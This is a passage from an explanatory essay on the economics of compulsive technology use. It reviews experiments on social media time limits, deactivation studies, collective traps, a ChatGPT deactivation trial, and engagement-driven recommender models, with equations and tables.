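| Use in the two periods after the bonus ended | 19, then 12 minutes a day lower | Habit formation |
| Use between the announcement and the bonus | 5 minutes a day lower; 2 in the second half | Projection bias |
| Use with optional limits | 22 minutes a day lower (16%) | Self-control problems |
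| Forecasts by people with neither treatment | 6 minutes a day too low (4%) | Naivety |
| Value placed on the limits and the bonus | $4.20 and $64 for three weeks | Awareness of self-control problems |

### After the payments stopped, and before they started

Three to six weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than other participants. If use depended only on that day's incentives, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended. The lasting reduction is what we would expect if use also depended on a habit stock built up by past use, but it doesn't show whether the habit was good. People may have learned to fill their evenings differently or lost touch with online friends, or a recommender may have adapted to their lighter use.

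People who expect their current use to form a habit should start cutting down before the payments begin, as they would before an announced price rise. The bonus group used the apps 5 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the announcement. However, most of the drop came soon after the announcement, and people who were planning ahead would cut down most just before the payments. The group's use had also been slightly lower in the last days before the announcement, so part of the difference may be chance.

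For these reasons Allcott and colleagues relied on the second half of the waiting period, when the difference was 2 minutes. Their model predicts a difference of 16 minutes if people have full foresight, so the actual response was about 12 per cent of the predicted one. They estimate projection bias at 0.90, on a scale where 0 means full attention to the habit and 1 means none, but the estimate depends heavily on the period used. Using the whole waiting period gives 0.73, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.97, according to the paper's appendix. The text messages that reminded participants of the dates may also have discouraged early cuts, since they included the sentence "There is no bonus for changing your screen time before then."

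Unlike Chaloupka and colleagues' smokers, participants knew that the effect would last. Just before the payments began, they predicted the later reductions fairly accurately, if anything overestimating them. They still acted as if they hadn't foreseen these reductions, so telling them how habits grow might achieve little.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Of the people with the limit tool, 89 per cent set a binding limit at some point, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks. Allcott and colleagues call a limit binding if it would have reduced the person's use in the weeks before the experiment. Someone who sticks to her plans has no reason to restrict her own later use in this way. The Allcott and colleagues brief of June 2026 gives only the 89 per cent, which correctly measures how many people tried the tool but overstates how many kept using it.

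The limits people set would have cut their earlier use across all apps by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them strictly. Their use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because they kept extending the limits. About 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, which people had been less likely to limit. Participants also estimated that they spent about 4 more minutes a day on the six apps on other devices. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other phone apps, and people who received it reported using the six apps less on their other devices too. Allcott and colleagues do not explain why the limits and the bonus differed in this way.

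Both treatments helped more among people who had started with more addiction symptoms or more interest in cutting down. For these people, the effects on a combined measure of addiction symptoms, well-being and satisfaction with phone use were two to three times as large as for others. A tool that everyone can ignore may therefore help people like Daniel with little inconvenience to people like Ruth.

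### Forecasts of one's own use

Before each period, a survey showed participants their average daily use over the previous three weeks and asked them to predict their average for the coming period. They could earn $1 or $5 for a prediction within 15 minutes of their actual average. Participants who received neither treatment still underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day on average. They underestimated it in every survey, even though their use was fairly steady, so an unexpected event is unlikely to explain the error.

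This 6-minute bias is much smaller than the one Chaloupka and colleagues found among smokers, and small compared with the errors in individual forecasts. Among participants offered $1 for accuracy, forecasts were off by an average of about 35 minutes, counting misses in either direction. The bias is good evidence of some naivety in the group, but a single user's forecast would provide very little information about that user.

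### How 22 minutes becomes 48

To estimate how much of people's use came from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues needed a model of how temptation and habit interact. Let x be hours of use a day in a three-week period and s the habit stock at its start. The stock in the next period is

s' = ρ(s + x)

where ρ is the share that carries over. Judged in advance, the utility of a period is

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

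Here η is negative and measures how quickly further use loses its value, and ζ measures how much the habit makes another hour more attractive. φ is the habit's direct benefit or harm, ξ is the person's underlying taste for the apps, and p is the price of an hour. At the time of use, the person acts as if this utility included an extra γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. Unlike in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, resisting temptation does not itself reduce utility.

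Consider a user who ignores the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, as participants nearly did. She goes on until another moment of use adds nothing:

ηx + ζs + ξ − p + γ = 0

If her use is steady, her stock is steady too, so s = ρ(s + x), which gives s = ρx/(1 − ρ). Putting this into the first equation gives

x = (ξ − p + γ) / (−η − ζρ/(1 − ρ))

The experiment supplies the numbers. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so η is −2.50/0.93 = −2.68. The two periods after the bonus give the habit. Write k for ζ/(−η), the extra use that each unit of stock brings about. The reductions should then be

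19.2 = kρ × 55.9

12.3 = k(ρ × 19.2 + ρ² × 55.9)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 12.3/19.2 = 19.2/55.9 + ρ, so ρ is about 0.30. This makes k about 1.15 and ζ about 3.08.

Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed all temptation. They used the effect in the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes, rather than the 12-week average of 22, because habits had not yet had time to adjust. This gives a temptation estimate, γ, of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce people's use to what they would choose in advance. By the same conversion, the 6-minute forecast error is worth $0.27 an hour, so participants failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

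Without any habit, temptation would add γ/(−η) = 1.09/2.68 = 0.41 hours a day, the same 24 minutes. With the habit, the denominator falls from 2.68 to 2.68 − 3.08 × 0.30/0.70, or about 1.37. Temptation then adds 1.09/1.37 = 0.80 hours, or 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes. The habit doubles the effect because each hour spent because of temptation makes later hours more attractive, and temptation also acts again in those later hours.

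This calculation goes well beyond the observed data. If the equations were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits faded, from 24 minutes in the first period to roughly 33, 38 and 41 in the next three. Instead it shrank slightly, and in the final week it was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Either is possible, but the measured reduction of about 20 minutes is much better supported than the calculated 48 minutes.

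The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 48 minutes is 34 to 75, which accounts only for sampling error. Participants with the limit tool still said they would ideally have cut their phone use by a further 9.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for those without it. If the limits therefore removed only about 38 per cent of temptation, the model's estimate of use due to self-control problems is 123 of the 153 minutes. Other methods in the appendix give estimates of about 43 minutes or more.

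Individual estimates also vary widely around the average. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for about a quarter of participants (26 per cent in the paper, 22 per cent in the brief) and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These individual figures come from the limits people chose to set, so a naive user who saw no need for a limit would look like someone with no problem.

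### What a future incentive is worth

People who expect to overuse the apps should value the bonus for more than the money. Before learning whether they would get it, participants chose between the bonus and a series of fixed payments from $150 down to nothing. A few randomly selected participants received what they had chosen in one of these comparisons, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully.

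The bonus was equivalent to paying the average person $7.03 a day and charging $2.50 for each hour of use. Participants' forecasts imply that they expected to keep about $3 a day. A consistent person should value the offer at less than that, because she has to give up hours she enjoys to earn the money. Each hour she gives up is worth between nothing and $2.50 to her, so the charge lowers the offer's daily value by $2.50 times the average of her daily hours with and without the bonus. For the average participant, that reduction is $5.09, so the offer is worth 7.03 − 5.09 = $1.94 a day.

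Participants valued the bonus at $3.20 a day. The extra $1.26 is what they would pay to change their own behaviour. 24 per cent said they had wanted an incentive to use their phones less even if it meant a smaller payment, and this group placed the highest extra value on the bonus. The estimate of total temptation from this method is $1.61 an hour, higher than the $1.09 estimated from the time limits.

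Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks, though only 58 per cent would give up anything. The model puts the harm from temptation at a similar $4.62 over three weeks. The user's loss rises from almost nothing for the first excess minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last, so the average rate is half of that, or 22 cents a day for 24.3 excess minutes.

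According to the brief, this would be about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. The brief also cites estimates that individual platforms give their American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so people can overuse a product and still be much better off with it than without. None of these calculations includes φ, the direct benefit or harm of the habit, which the experiment could not measure.

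### Whether people accept any restriction

Someone might accept a commitment device because she misunderstood it or wanted to please the researcher. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for this with 1,248 members of an American gym. They offered each person a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment is never worth more, so choosing it looks like a wish for self-control. Forty-nine per cent chose it when the threshold was 12 visits, 64 per cent when it was 8, and 32 per cent when it was 16.

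Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, though hardly anyone needs help to stay away from a gym. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and they can't have been using both as a remedy for weak self-control. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that people had simply mixed up the two kinds of contract, and attribute much of the demand to errors in judging what the contracts were worth.

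Those who took the contracts to exercise more lost between $8 and $19 on average, depending on the threshold, because many missed the target and forfeited the $80. Savers made a similar mistake in *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment by the economist Anett John. Low-income clients chose their own savings plans and penalties for breaking them, and 55 per cent defaulted and lost money.

The gym members had self-control problems, and on average they knew it. When asked to value a payment for each visit, they added $1.78 to $3.00 for every additional visit it would cause. But the extra value a member placed on the payment was unrelated to whether she accepted a contract. When Carrera and colleagues told some members that people at this gym tended to overestimate their attendance, the extra value rose but demand for the contracts to go more fell, and people who expect to miss visits do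 have good reason to avoid a penalty for missing them.

Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants used a simple tool for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. They add that estimating temptation from how people value an incentive, the method Carrera and colleagues prefer, gave an even larger figure. In their data, people who set tighter limits also placed more extra value on the bonus, with a correlation of 0.47.

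This reply is good on the main point, since the limits reduced use for weeks after the last survey, when participants had little reason to keep pleasing anyone. It is weaker on how many people wanted a restriction. At the start, 34 per cent of participants said they were "not at all" interested in limiting their phone use, but only 11 per cent of those with the tool never set a binding limit. Because participants were given the tool at random, many of the uninterested must have set a limit after the survey guided them through it. Keeping a limit also took no effort, because it stayed in place until the person changed it. The amount people would pay for the tool correlated at only 0.12 with the extra value they placed on the bonus, although both should reflect the same wish for self-control.

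### Who took part, and when

Participants had an average age of 34, compared with 48 for American adults. Sixty-seven per cent had a college degree, against 30 per cent nationally, and 61 per cent were women. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups raises the modelled effect of temptation from 48 minutes to 52, but this can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as willingness to let researchers track one's phone. Allcott and colleagues also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use. These people made up about 5 per cent of those surveyed and were presumably among the most aware of a problem.

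The experiment ran from March to July 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Eighty-eight per cent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. Participants reported wanting to cut their use by slightly less than they had in 2019, but also thought their phones were doing slightly less to improve their lives. Their answers about 2019 relied on memory. The effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic changed, which is perhaps better evidence that the results don't depend on it.

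The experiment may understate how much self-control problems add to social media use across a whole population. Its two thousand participants were scattered across a country, so they barely affected what their friends saw online. If everyone used social media less, there would be fewer posts to read and fewer messages to answer, and use would probably fall further.

### Short videos and short delays

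The apps have also changed since 2020, most obviously through the spread of short videos. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, separated habit from temptation in short-video viewing without an experiment, using purchase records from an American app that sells a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which cost less per episode in large packages, so someone who intends to watch the whole series should buy a large package. Paying viewers' purchases suggest that they intended to watch for 28 minutes, but they watched for 51, and 39 per cent of them spent more than they needed to.

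Bao reports that viewers kept making small purchases at much the same rate however many episodes they had seen. This makes it less likely that they were cautiously buying one small package to find out whether they liked the series and then another because they did, since after many episodes they should have known their tastes. However, the estimates also assume that viewers are entirely naive.

In Bao's model, the temptation of the next episodes extends only 4.7 minutes ahead on average. In simulations, a compulsory two-minute break before each purchase removes about a quarter of the harm from temptation, and a ten-minute break removes more than half. Allcott and colleagues tested the same idea directly in their experiment by randomly assigning people different delays before they could extend a limit. They write in their brief that a study of those delays is forthcoming. If temptation fades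 quickly, people who have to wait a few minutes will make choices closer to the ones they would have made in advance, and anyone with a good reason to continue still can.

A delay might suit an AI assistant better than a fixed limit, because the program that keeps Daniel up talking about Rome may also help him one night with an urgent tax letter. The 31 per cent figure covers six kinds of app and dates from more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the share of assistant use that comes from weak self-control could be quite different. A researcher could measure that share with the same forecasts, limits and temporary payment, but would have to track every assistant a person uses. Otherwise Daniel could reach his limit on one and carry on with another.

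## Experiments that take the product away

Time limits show how much people would cut back if they could, but not whether they would be better off without the product. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up the product for a set time and compare them with users who keep it. They usually first ask how much money each person would want in return, and economists often treat that amount as a measure of the product's value to that person.

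### What a price includes

To find the lowest payment for which a user would close her account for four weeks, a researcher asks her to name a price, and a computer then draws an amount at random. If the amount is at least as high as her price, she receives it and closes her account. If it is lower, she keeps the account and gets nothing. Exaggerating can only hurt her under this procedure, whereas she would have reason to exaggerate if the researcher paid whatever she asked. If four weeks of access are worth $40 to her but she asks for $60, a draw of $50 leaves her with an account she would rather have given up for the money.

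In economics, a person's willingness to accept is the lowest payment she would take to give up a product. It may be high because the product does her a lot of good, but a habit can also raise it. Suppose a man's evening is worth 4 units with an app and −6 without it, because he misses it so much. He would want 10 units to go without it for an evening. If he had never started using the app, his evening would have been worth 5, so the app leaves him 1 unit worse off even though he would want 10 to give it up.

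The effect of temptation on the payment a person asks for depends on when the researcher asks. In the earlier example, Daniel would want 1.6 units at ten at night to give up a late session, but the day before he would have paid 1.4 to be locked out. Only the first evening of a four-week break is immediate, so if Daniel foresaw his lapses, he might accept the break without payment. But if he feels a strong pull while answering and assumes it will last all month, temptation can also raise the payment he asks for a long break.

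How much money people want for leaving an app also depends on whether others use it. A student may want a lot to leave an app where her friends make plans, even if she wishes none of them had ever joined.

### Facebook and Instagram before two elections

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median participant valued four weeks of Facebook access at about $100, but people who gave it up reported higher well-being than those who kept it. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

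Participants who had gone without Facebook kept using it less after the experiment, and they valued it less than before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users benefit. Participants may have valued Facebook less because a habit had faded, or because they had found life without it better than they expected, and neither explanation requires a self-control problem.

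Two of these economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, later joined a much larger team, including researchers at Facebook's owner, Meta, to run a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and accepted $25 a week to leave it. A randomly chosen 27 per cent left for six weeks and the rest for one. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups knew they were in a deactivation study, so that knowledge was less likely to make them answer differently or drop out at different rates.

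Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. On average, the effects were equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, and seven earlier, much smaller social media experiments averaged 0.11.

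An average gain of 0.06 could mean that every user gained a little, or that one in ten gained 0.6 and the rest nothing. The researchers found the largest Instagram effect, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24, though they had not planned that comparison. They found no clear difference between heavier and lighter users, so time spent was a poor predictor of who would benefit from leaving.

The experiment also measured the effect of leaving one platform rather than all social media. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less a day and spent all of that time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. People who scroll compulsively may have kept doing so on other apps.

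Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and the results may not hold for the rest. But studies without random assignment have worse problems. When Allcott and colleagues analysed the same data by comparing users with each other, or by following the same users over time, their estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A company that compared its usage logs with its users' moods could easily make the same errors.

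### Wishing that everyone would stop

When one person leaves a platform, her friends stay on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then together with the other participating students at their university. They told the students that they would carry out a joint deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of a university. The average answers were:

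| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| A user leaves after researchers have asked the others to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves together, valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All users leave, valued by non-users | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using the platform when a share X of the others use it, and u(0, X) her utility from staying off it. If nobody uses it, her utility is 0. The price she wants for leaving alone is

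u(1, X) − u(0, X)

whereas the platform's existence is worth u(1, X) to her. Bursztyn and colleagues call her situation a product market trap if the price is positive but u(1, X) is negative, so that she uses the platform and would still prefer that nobody did.

For the average TikTok user, u(1, X) is −24 and the price is 55, so u(0, X) is −24 − 55 = −79. Her $55 price therefore reflects how unpleasant missing out would be, not a benefit from TikTok. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that a platform's earliest users typically benefit, because they join when there is little to miss. As the platform grows, more of its new users join to avoid being left out.

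The $39 in the table suggests that an agreement to leave together would be hard to keep. If we treat the other students as having left, the average user's four possible outcomes are:

- She is the only one on TikTok: 39
- Nobody is on TikTok: 0
- Everyone is on TikTok: −24
- Everyone except her is on TikTok: −79

A student does better by using TikTok whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if nobody used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a student may still enjoy using TikTok after most others have quit because she is one of the few on campus who know the latest trends.

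A person in a collective trap, unlike someone with a self-control problem, can have consistent preferences. She would choose TikTok whether she decided a month in advance, at nine in the evening or at midnight. A lock on her own phone would make her $55 worse off, and only a lock on everyone's would help. Daniel needs a lock on his own assistant, whatever other people do with theirs.

Researchers asked Instagram and TikTok users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Among the Instagram users, 76 per cent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. Among the TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

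The joint deactivation never took place, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. The students had thought it fairly likely (45 per cent on average in the Instagram study), but their answers are still predictions about something they had never experienced. The Instagram result is also weaker than the TikTok one. The median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to leave, so the negative average comes from a minority who strongly disliked the platform. On TikTok, 60 per cent of users preferred that everyone leave for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it.

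The researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or the questions had led them towards negative answers. These users placed a positive value on the apps even when everyone would lose them. But that value was lower than the payment they wanted for giving up the apps while others kept them, so part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram may have nothing to do with missing out.

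If everyone left one platform, they might meet again on another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more if all TikTok users had to leave at once than if only they had to leave.

### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and would accept $40 a week to go without AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses belonging to AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any from a phone.

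Most of these people used ChatGPT as a tool. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). A fall of that size would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations). They didn't spend significantly more time socialising overall, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or hours worked.

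Some participants had started asking people instead of an assistant, for example asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In the 14-day group's written answers, 7.7 per cent described turning to people in this way, 41.5 per cent described better social interactions and 42.3 per cent reported little or no change. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not vary with daily time on ChatGPT.

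Two weeks after the break, 442 participants answered another survey. The 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. People may have overstated how much they had cut back, but the estimate from the records (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations in time spent, p = 0.80) is too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the one they reported.

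### What the trial supports

The trial is good evidence that some people see other people more when they can't use an assistant, because random assignment rules out the explanation that lonelier people use AI more. The size of the effect is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. When a trial is too small to detect the true effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

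Participants also knew how long their break was. Someone who has gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel closer to people and answer accordingly. The lack of any effect on mood suggests that the 14-day group didn't inflate all their answers, but they may still have inflated those about social life. People who complied also earned more for the longer break ($80 for 14 days, compared with $5.71 for one), which may be why only 14 per cent of the 14-day group had dropped out by the end, compared with 26 per cent of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose social lives were improving, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the longer break.

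The $40 condition excluded anyone who valued AI assistants at more than that. Some of those people probably depend on an assistant for their work, and others may be unable to imagine stopping. The condition would also have attracted people who wanted to cut down anyway and were glad to be paid for it. We therefore can't infer from the trial how a typical ChatGPT user would fare, and we don't know whether its participants were more or less prone to compulsive use than other users.

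Even if loneliness fell by exactly 0.10, this would not show that anyone had been using AI compulsively. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for recipes because it takes a minute, while ringing her mother takes half an hour. If she knows she will talk to her mother less and prefers to have the time, she is following a consistent plan. A break from AI would make her less lonely but leave her less time for other things. If she never noticed the calls had stopped, she misjudged the effects of her choice, and telling her might be enough to correct the mistake. Her use is compulsive only if she means to ring her mother and keeps opening the assistant instead. In all three cases, she would be less lonely after two weeks without the assistant.

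The trial also doesn't show that people were better off overall without AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed.

### What a better trial would add

To identify compulsion, researchers would need to know what people had planned. Before the break, they could ask participants how much they intended to use an assistant and how much they expected to, then compare the answers with logs from the one-day group. They could also ask for the lowest payment each person would accept, rather than only whether she would accept $40, and repeat the question after the break, as in the 2020 Facebook study.

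Researchers would learn more by asking people to price one evening without the product than two weeks without it. They could ask the day before and again at ten that night, as in the earlier snack example. Averaged over many evenings, Ruth's two prices should match, whereas Daniel would pay to be locked out when asked the day before but want to be paid to stop when asked at night.

Asking about a joint break could reveal a collective trap. For example, a student who uses an assistant for her essays only because her classmates do might want a high price to stop alone but be willing to pay for the whole class to stop. Self-reported outcomes would still be a problem, but researchers could ask friends or relatives how often they had seen the participant, or count her calls from phone records.

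The most direct addition would be a third group, whose assistant closes only when they reach a daily limit they set before the trial. This group should get much of the benefit of a full break if people are lonelier because they use AI more than they plan to, but very little if they are lonelier because of quick questions they fully intend to ask.

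## Recommenders that learn from engagement

Experiments with limits, payments and breaks change how much people use a product, but mostly treat the product as fixed. A recommender changes as people use it, and it can make overuse worse even if nobody at the company wants that. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of potato chips, modeled how this happens. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

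### Longer sessions, for better or worse

A user in the model watches one item after another, such as videos in a feed. Her deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item until she has had enough, and after each item she still wants more with probability q. The time she spends on an item would be worth W to her elsewhere, so her net value is v − W from an item she wants and −W from one she no longer wants. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

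On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items, and impulse keeps her for another p/(1 − p) after that:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Welfare here means welfare as her deliberate self judges it. That self knows about the impulse and decides whether to open the app in the first place, so a user with negative expected welfare stays away. With W set to 1, different kinds of content have these effects:

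| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| More moreish still | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9, if she came | −1.5, so she quits |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer, but less valuable | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish. By the time p reaches about 0.71, sessions have grown from 6 items to 7.5, which looks like success, but she gains nothing from her visits. After any further increase, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. This offers another explanation for quitting "cold turkey". Becker and Murphy's addict quits when her stock of past use falls below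 a threshold, whereas this user quits because the feed gets worse, with no change in her tastes.

The last row of the table involves no extra temptation, yet her welfare falls from 1.5 to 1 while her sessions nearly double. This could happen if a platform replaced one short instructional video with a long series. A company could therefore remove every tempting feature and still make users worse off by aiming for long sessions.

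Moreishness isn't always bad either, because more tempting content may also be better. If v rises with p as v = 1.5 + p, her welfare increases until p is about 0.55, where she watches 6.2 items for a net gain of 4. Sessions are longest when p is 0.87, where she watches nearly 12 items and gains nothing.

Even with a full record of session lengths, the platform could not tell which kind of content it has. The formula for length and the whole distribution of lengths stay the same if p and q are swapped. A person who wants five items and watches six therefore leaves the same record as a person who wants two and watches six, provided the second person values those two enough to keep coming back.

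Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could learn more by inserting breaks into the feed. People who still want more will continue after a break, but those who were staying only on impulse will probably leave. If many people leave at breaks, the content is probably moreish. But some may leave because the interruption annoys them, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can't tell from the data alone how breaks affect people.

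### Quick reactions and considered choices

Real platforms record more than session length, and some of what they record may be better evidence of what people want. On Facebook, people scroll through friends' posts in the News Feed and react to some of them, while in People You May Know they decide whether to add someone as a friend. Agan, Davenport and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans for *Automating Automaticity* (2023), and respondents reported giving more thought to adding friends than to interacting with posts. The researchers therefore expected the News Feed to reproduce more of people's unintended biases than People You May Know. They looked for a bias towards users' own racial group, which is easier to measure than overuse.

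Researchers asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and rate posts from people among the first 60 items in their feeds, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster, and participants did not know the study was about race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed placed those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no bias in friend suggestions, which 436 of these users also rated, and could rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places.

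The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The feed ranked posts from a user's own group 1.11 places higher. The estimated gap for friend suggestions was small, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.84 places.

Users showed little preference for their own group when they rated posts, but they did favour it when they reacted or commented. For 104 of the Americans, interviewers also recorded the last ten posts that they had reacted to or commented on. Posts from their own group made up 45 per cent of the ten they most wanted to see, 51 per cent of the first ten in their feeds and 60 per cent of those they had interacted with.

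Facebook's two systems differ in ways other than how carefully people use them. Agan and colleagues also adjusted for different things in each, using users' ratings of how much they wanted to see a post in one and how familiar they were with a suggested friend in the other. To isolate the effect of haste, the researchers asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names were randomly assigned. People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, the difference was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 for those who weren't, and neither was statistically significant. The evidence that haste causes the bias is therefore mixed. The audit is more convincing evidence for the narrower claim that a feed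 can depart systematically from what its users say they want.

Agan and colleagues suggest correcting the ranking by comparing quick behaviour with slower behaviour. Suppose a kind of video is worth 4 to viewers, but they watch it as if it were worth 7 and press "like" as if it were worth 5. The platform can measure only the 7 and the 5. If it knows that watching exaggerates the value three times as much as liking does, it can work out that the errors are 3 and 1 and recover the 4. If it wrongly assumes that watching exaggerates only twice as much, it will infer errors of 4 and 2 and put the value at 3. The correction also goes wrong if the two behaviours differ for some other reason, such as people watching cookery videos for pleasure but rarely pressing "like".

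### What people say they want to see

A more direct approach is to ask people about each item and rank by their answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared such a ranking with the one Twitter (now X) used. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for them, while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

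Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about that side. People's choices of which accounts to follow could not alone explain the difference, because both sets of tweets reflected those choices.

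Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose. Yet randomised experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the service with this ranking than with a chronological feed. An analyst who relied on time spent would therefore conclude that people preferred the engagement ranking, but participants' answers about political tweets did not support that conclusion.

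Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced people's existing political views. Nobody used this feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have stayed longer, come back more often or been more satisfied after a month. Participants also answered questions about individual tweets, not about a whole session.

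In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users. They attribute the mismatch between those values and the users' stated values to conflicts within engagement. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove the mismatch.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

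Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a recommender that uses both choices and ratings. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, its immediate appeal. (This v is not the v in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.) The user chooses the option with the highest score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

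where λ is the weight the user puts on enrichment. The options include something outside the platform, such as sleep or another app. The recommender aims to maximise the enrichment people get from what they end up doing, whether or not they do it on the platform.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a user who might otherwise gamble online and a student who ought to be revising for an exam. Suppose both have a λ of 0.25 and the options have these values:

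| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
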